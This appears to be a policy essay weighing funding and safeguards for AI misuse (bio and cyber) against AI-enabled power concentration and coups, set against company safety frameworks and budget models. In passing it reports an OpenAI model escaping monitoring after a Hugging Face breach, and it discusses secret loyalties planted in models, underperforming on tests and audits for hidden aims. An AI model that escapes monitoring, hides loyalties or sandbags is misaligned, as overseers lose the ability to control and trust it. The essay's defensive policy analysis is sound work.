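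Forethought's model of one country outgrowing the others also depends on the disputed claim that growth will keep accelerating. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, which summarises another paper by Thorstad, gives five reasons to doubt that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate, including that such a claim needs extraordinary evidence. Those doubts apply to worldwide lock-in much more than to a coup in one country.

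### The same discount for misuse

Some claims about misuse are also extraordinary. Ord estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe from biology over the next century at about one in 30. Thorstad said that most experts are deeply sceptical of this figure, though others on the forum where he wrote this disputed his description of expert opinion. No uplift trial comes close to testing Ord's estimate. A critic who rejects permanent dictatorship as speculative should demand just as much evidence for extinction by engineered disease.

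The easiest mistake is to discount only the estimate for power concentration. The illustration used an error of 0.5 for misuse, which might suit an estimate of how much AI helps with laboratory work. But the funder wants to know about deaths, which also depend on intent, release and the public response, and nobody has measured those. Someone who quotes a trial's margin of error beside an estimate of total harm is making this mistake.

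The forecasts collected by Parry and colleagues give a rough idea of a more realistic error. The middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 powers of ten if the forecasts follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The whole group could be wrong together, so their disagreement doesn't measure their error directly, but an error of 0.5 for the complete path looks far too small.

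With an error of 1.7, the median estimate for misuse shrinks from ten times the typical value to 1.8 times, below concentration's 2.5. Concentration also has the higher mean, about 21 compared with 13 for misuse. That lead isn't secure either, because it relies on the invented assumption that concentration starts ten times higher. If the error for concentration were 3 instead of 2, its median would fall to 1.6, slightly below the median for misuse.

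Better laboratory trials would change the estimate for misuse only slightly. If the errors in the different steps are independent, and the laboratory step contributes 0.5 to the total error of 1.7, a trial that removed that step's error completely would raise the median for misuse from 1.8 to 1.9.

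## Dividing tests, safeguards and money between the two risks

AI companies test whether new models can help with biological and cyber attacks, and sometimes hold back a model that does too well. They have no comparable test for whether a model would help someone seize power. The lack of a test is a good reason to guard against a coup in other ways, but it doesn't determine how much effort the risk should get.

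### What gets onto the lists

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for a "Tracked Category", a risk that OpenAI tests for in each major new model and prepares safeguards against. The last column of the table gives a judgement of how well an AI-enabled coup would meet each condition.

| Condition | What it requires | Would a coup meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a path from advanced AI to severe harm | Probably, since Forethought has described several |
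| Measurable | Tests can measure abilities that closely track the potential for harm | Mostly not yet |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A violent coup might, but a bloodless one might not |
| Net new | Nobody could do it in the same way, or as cheaply, with the tools of 2021 | Yes, if the plotters need no soldiers |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can put it right | Lock-in would, but slow backsliding might not |

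Better tests alone might not get coups onto this list, because cancelling elections without killing anyone or damaging the economy could fall outside OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

OpenAI already tracks one danger that no safe experiment could reproduce, which is that AI could improve itself so fast that people lose control of it. OpenAI watches for a precursor instead. One sign that a model is Critical for self-improvement would be several months in which the company made progress five times as fast as in 2024. Companies could treat coups the same way, for example by tracking how often auditors miss planted loyalties.

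Risks that don't meet the conditions can become "Research Categories". For these, OpenAI promises to work out how the harm could happen, develop tests, and publish summaries where it can. Nuclear weapons are in this group, partly because fully studying their development requires classified information. OpenAI also accepts that developers may need strong safeguards against harms that have never happened, so it doesn't require a precedent before it acts. None of its five Research Categories covers people using AI to seize power, though the ones on models that underperform in tests or undermine safeguards are relevant to secret loyalties.

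OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it didn't meet the conditions, and said it would rely on its rules for users and on investigations of abuse. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision as a whole split safety experts, some of whom praised its clearer risk categories. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with California law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, includes harmful manipulation as one of four risks, alongside cyber attacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

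The EU Code names the same four. OpenAI still calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The company had to cover this risk before it knew how to measure it, so it chose monitoring. Manipulation includes interference in elections, so the category overlaps with power concentration, but it doesn't cover a president who commands an army of robots. The new document didn't replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as still the foundation for managing its most serious risks.

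The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar list, covering the same kinds of weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation, automated AI research and models with aims of their own. Anthropic has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Laws based on a company's list may leave out the same risks.

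After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise its framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but its *Path to Astra* still applied the existing threshold to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards again in November, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published new criteria. The changes it announced in August mostly concern models that act without permission, so they give little reason to expect a category for executives or officials who use an obedient model to take power.

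### Tests for attacks and laws against coups

Amodei worries more about the seizure of power than about attacks, but he proposes no tests for it. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, would require outside experts to test models for four risks: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The requirement would cover every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the government could block a model's release if it judged the risk unacceptable.

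He proposes legal limits to guard against the seizure of power. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to courts, laws and senior officials instead of blindly following orders, and judges might hold an off switch. Governments couldn't use fully autonomous weapons at home, or get round limits on surveillance by buying people's data from private companies. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to AI as capable as the AI used against them.

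Testing suits misuse better than it suits power concentration. A test can show that a model finds software flaws, whoever is using it. But a robotic weapon that always obeys may be safe under one chain of command and dangerous under another, so testing the weapon can't show whether it is safe. A ban on domestic use works without an estimate of how likely a coup is, and it gives up little as long as police forces don't depend on such weapons.

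Amodei would let the government block a release only because of one of the four tested risks, with protection against political favouritism. A vaguer rule could itself help to concentrate power. If officials could block any model that might "concentrate power", a president could use the rule to punish a company that had refused a military contract.

Amodei's proposal is weaker on AI companies. He argues that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, but his bans and legal duties against seizing power apply to the state. For companies, he relies on the regulation of the four risks and on voluntary arrangements such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. These wouldn't necessarily catch an executive who planted a secret loyalty or reserved the best model for a few insiders. Because Amodei runs an AI company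 himself, a policy adviser should ask whether the limits he proposes for governments have equivalents for companies like his.

### The case for waiting

The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts first published for governments in 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments may choose ineffective or unnecessary measures if they act early on limited evidence, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared when the harm arrives.

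Amodei makes a good case for having waited to propose binding tests. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it didn't know which tests and safeguards would matter most. He warns that under a rigid list of requirements, a company could easily put 95% of its compliance effort into rules that matter little, while some of the biggest dangers are left out. Anthropic has seen this problem in its own voluntary policy, which is much easier to revise than a law. It therefore supported transparency laws first and proposed binding tests once it thought the dangers were clear.

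The same reasoning counts against a detailed licensing system for coup-related AI today, because nobody knows what the licences should require, but not against gathering evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. They point out that people used similar demands to delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels. They want regulation to begin by making it easier to identify and study AI risks.

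Waiting makes sense only if someone is collecting the evidence. Researchers can recruit volunteers for a biology trial without a company's help, but the evidence about secret loyalties or unmonitored use by executives is in records that the company controls. Anyone who recommends waiting should say who will examine those records and what finding would justify action.

Whether a risk can be measured should therefore mainly affect which tools are used against it. It can also affect the budget, because work with measurable results is easier to improve. But a funder who gives extra money to work on misuse for that reason shouldn't also treat the misuse tests as evidence that a coup is unlikely.

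### Turning weights into budget shares

A simple model shows how much a lower weight should change a budget. Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of spending on a risk does the same amount of good. Going from $1 million to $2 million then helps as much as going from $10 million to $20 million. A risk's weight, w, is proportional to the value of a doubling. It depends on how likely the risk is, how much harm it would do, and how much the work would reduce it. A funder with a budget of B divides it into x₁ and x₂ to get the highest value of

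w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂, where x₁ + x₂ = B

At the best division, an extra dollar does equal good on either risk, so w₁/x₁ = w₂/x₂. The first risk's share of the budget is therefore w₁/(w₁ + w₂). With equal weights, each risk gets 50%. If the funder cuts one risk's weight to half, that risk's share falls to 33%, and if to a tenth, 9%.

| Weight of power concentration compared with misuse | Its share with logarithmic returns | Its share with square-root returns |
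|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Half | 33% | 20% |
| A quarter | 20% | 6% |
| A tenth | 9% | 1% |

With logarithmic returns, even someone who gives power concentration a tenth of the weight of misuse should spend something on it. With square-root returns, the value of extra money falls more slowly, so the risk with the higher weight gets a larger share of the budget than it would with logarithmic returns. If every dollar did as much good as the last, that risk should get the whole budget. Nobody has measured which of these best describes spending on AI risks, so a funder should check whether a planned split depends on the assumption about returns.

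The shares also apply to total spending on the two risks, not to each funder's grants. Suppose, with invented figures, that others spend $80 million a year on misuse and $5 million on concentration, and a new funder has $15 million. If concentration has a tenth of misuse's weight, it should get about $9 million of the $100 million total, so the new funder would give $4 million to concentration and $11 million to misuse. If it has a quarter of misuse's weight, it should get $20 million, so all the new money should go to concentration. The next grant can therefore be better spent on a risk with a much lower weight if few others are funding it.

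Power concentration seems neglected. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working to reduce this risk from AI, and fewer who do so full time. But a field that small may not have enough good researchers to use a sudden $15 million well.

A funder can also spend money to reduce its own uncertainty. Suppose it thinks concentration is equally likely to have the same weight as misuse or a tenth of that weight. The average is 0.55 times the weight of misuse, so without more information the funder should give concentration 35% of the budget. If a study revealed the true weight, the funder could change that share to 50% or 9%. In the logarithmic model, such a study would be worth up to about 9% of the budget. Real studies are worth less because they reveal less, but the calculation shows why it can make sense to fund research on an uncertain risk before funding a large programme to address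 it.

### Feedback, delay and reversibility

Quick feedback makes work more valuable, because people can stop doing what fails. A team that builds a filter against dangerous biology questions can try to defeat it the same week, while a team that drafts a law on military command may not know for ten years whether the law works. Some work on power concentration is just as quick to check, such as testing whether auditors can find loyalties planted in a model. But quick feedback can mislead, because a filter that blocks 99% of test questions does nothing to stop an attacker who uses an open model.

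People can wait for a warning before building a safeguard only if they can finish it before the danger arrives. OpenAI expanded its monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a possible problem and adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors. Laws take much longer, and Amodei points out that Congress can need several years to act. If a law takes four years and the first clear warning comes two years before a coup becomes possible, a legislature that waits for the warning will finish the law two years after a coup becomes possible.

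This favours starting early on the slow parts of both problems. For power concentration, those include legislation and the rules for buying military AI. For misuse, they include stockpiling protective equipment and speeding up vaccine production.

Some chances to add safeguards also disappear with time. An army can more easily require a second person to approve every order to its robots if it does so before buying 10,000 that lack this feature. 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that get in their way, so it helps to establish them while courts and legislatures can still defend them. But there is also a strong case for funding work on misuse now, because developers have already judged that some models pass their thresholds for biological or cyber danger.

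The choice also depends on whether the harm can be reversed. A company can usually restore its computers after an attack, and the survivors of a pandemic can still change their laws, but lock-in could take away people's ability to change their laws. This favours work on concentration if the work makes lock-in less likely, but a funder who has already counted lasting harm in the weight given to the risk shouldn't count it again.

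Some safeguards are also harder to undo than others. A two-year grant expires, but an agency with the power to block releases may last for decades. When the evidence is weak, grants and reporting rules are a better starting point than permanent new powers.

### When restricting access makes the other risk worse

If a company withholds a model that could help someone make a virus, fewer attackers can use it. But the company's staff and chosen partners still can, which gives them an advantage over everyone else. The restricted releases of 2026 are a mild example.

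One of OpenAI's possible safeguards is "trust-based access", which gives dangerous capabilities only to users who are unlikely to do severe harm with them. This can work against terrorists, but the company's leaders have a large say over who counts as trustworthy. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, and the leaders, overseen by a board committee, can accept or reject its advice.

If an open model catches up after four months, the restriction no longer protects the public or gives insiders an advantage. A government could prolong the protection by banning the release of equally capable open models, but that would also prolong the insiders' advantage.

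It makes more sense to look for measures that reduce both risks, or reduce one without adding to the other, than to release every model openly. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, and open models do little to spread power if only a few companies can afford the computers to run millions of copies.

| Measure | Effect on misuse | Effect on power concentration | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
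| Screen orders for DNA and specialised equipment | Makes a biological attack harder to prepare | Leaves access to AI unchanged | Does nothing about cyber attacks |
| Give defenders early access under published rules, with an end date | Lets them repair flaws before attackers find them | Spreads the best AI beyond the company and limits how long it can withhold it | The company may still choose its friends unless outsiders review refusals |
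| Log all use inside the company, including by executives, and let an outsider read the logs | Helps to catch stolen accounts and staff who assist attackers | Makes secret use by leaders harder | Fails if leaders can switch off the logs |
| Require several people to approve changes to a model | Makes it harder for one employee to remove safeguards | Makes a secret loyalty harder to plant | Fails if all the approvers answer to the same person |
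| Audit models for hidden loyalties | Can find ones planted by spies or criminals | Can find ones planted by insiders | Auditors may miss them |

Companies already have parts of this system. OpenAI protects the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of its unreleased models with measures such as detailed logs and approval by several people. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also expects safeguards for Critical models to withstand malicious insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for outside review of the company's risk reports. Since April, Anthropic has let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request these reviews and approve the reviewers.

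80,000 Hours considers alignment audits, which look for hidden aims in a model, and security against a company's own staff "quite tractable". These may be good investments even for someone who cares mainly about misuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that concentration gets half the weight of misuse. A project that does 10 units of good against misuse alone scores 10. One that does 7 units against each risk scores 10.5 (7 + 3.5), although it does less against misuse.

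### Funding what people can count

Funders typically make the mistake of favouring whatever work produces numbers. A biology benchmark gives a score for every new model, so a funder can easily show its board what the money bought. A lawyer who spends a year persuading a defence ministry to require a second approval for robot orders may have nothing to report until the ministry agrees. If the funder judges both projects by how many results they produce, its budget will shift towards benchmarks without anyone deciding that misuse is the bigger risk.

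Some reports make this error by counting the models tested or questions written without mentioning any decision that changed. Funders make it when they pay for another biology benchmark although models already beat experts on most of the existing ones. Before paying for a test, a funder should ask what a developer or government would do differently after a high score and after a low one. If the answer is the same, the money would do more good elsewhere, perhaps on other misuse work such as screening DNA orders.

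Funders should scrutinize work on power concentration even though it is hard to measure. Grantees can still promise something that others can check, such as a draft contract clause for military AI or an experiment in which auditors search a model for planted loyalties. An essay that only describes another way a coup might happen deserves less money because it is easy to write and has little chance of failing.

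### When to move the money

A funder can write down in advance which observations would change the split, and by how much. For example, if returns are logarithmic, a finding that raised the weight on power concentration from a quarter to half of the weight on misuse would raise power concentration's share of the funding from 20% to 33%.

These observations should move effort towards misuse:

- A large laboratory trial of current models finds that novices finish significantly more often with AI.
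- Attackers shut down a well-defended power or hospital network for days, and investigators conclude that they couldn't have done it without AI.
- An open model without effective safeguards becomes as dangerous as the models that leading developers restrict.
- Auditors find nearly every loyalty that researchers plant, and armies require independent approval for orders to autonomous weapons.

These should move effort towards power concentration:

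- One developer withholds its best model from all outside customers for six months while its rivals fall further behind.
- Auditors with full access miss most planted loyalties in models like those an army is buying.
- A government uses a safety rule to punish an AI company that opposed it.
- DNA suppliers in every major country screen their orders, and new trials with current models find little uplift.
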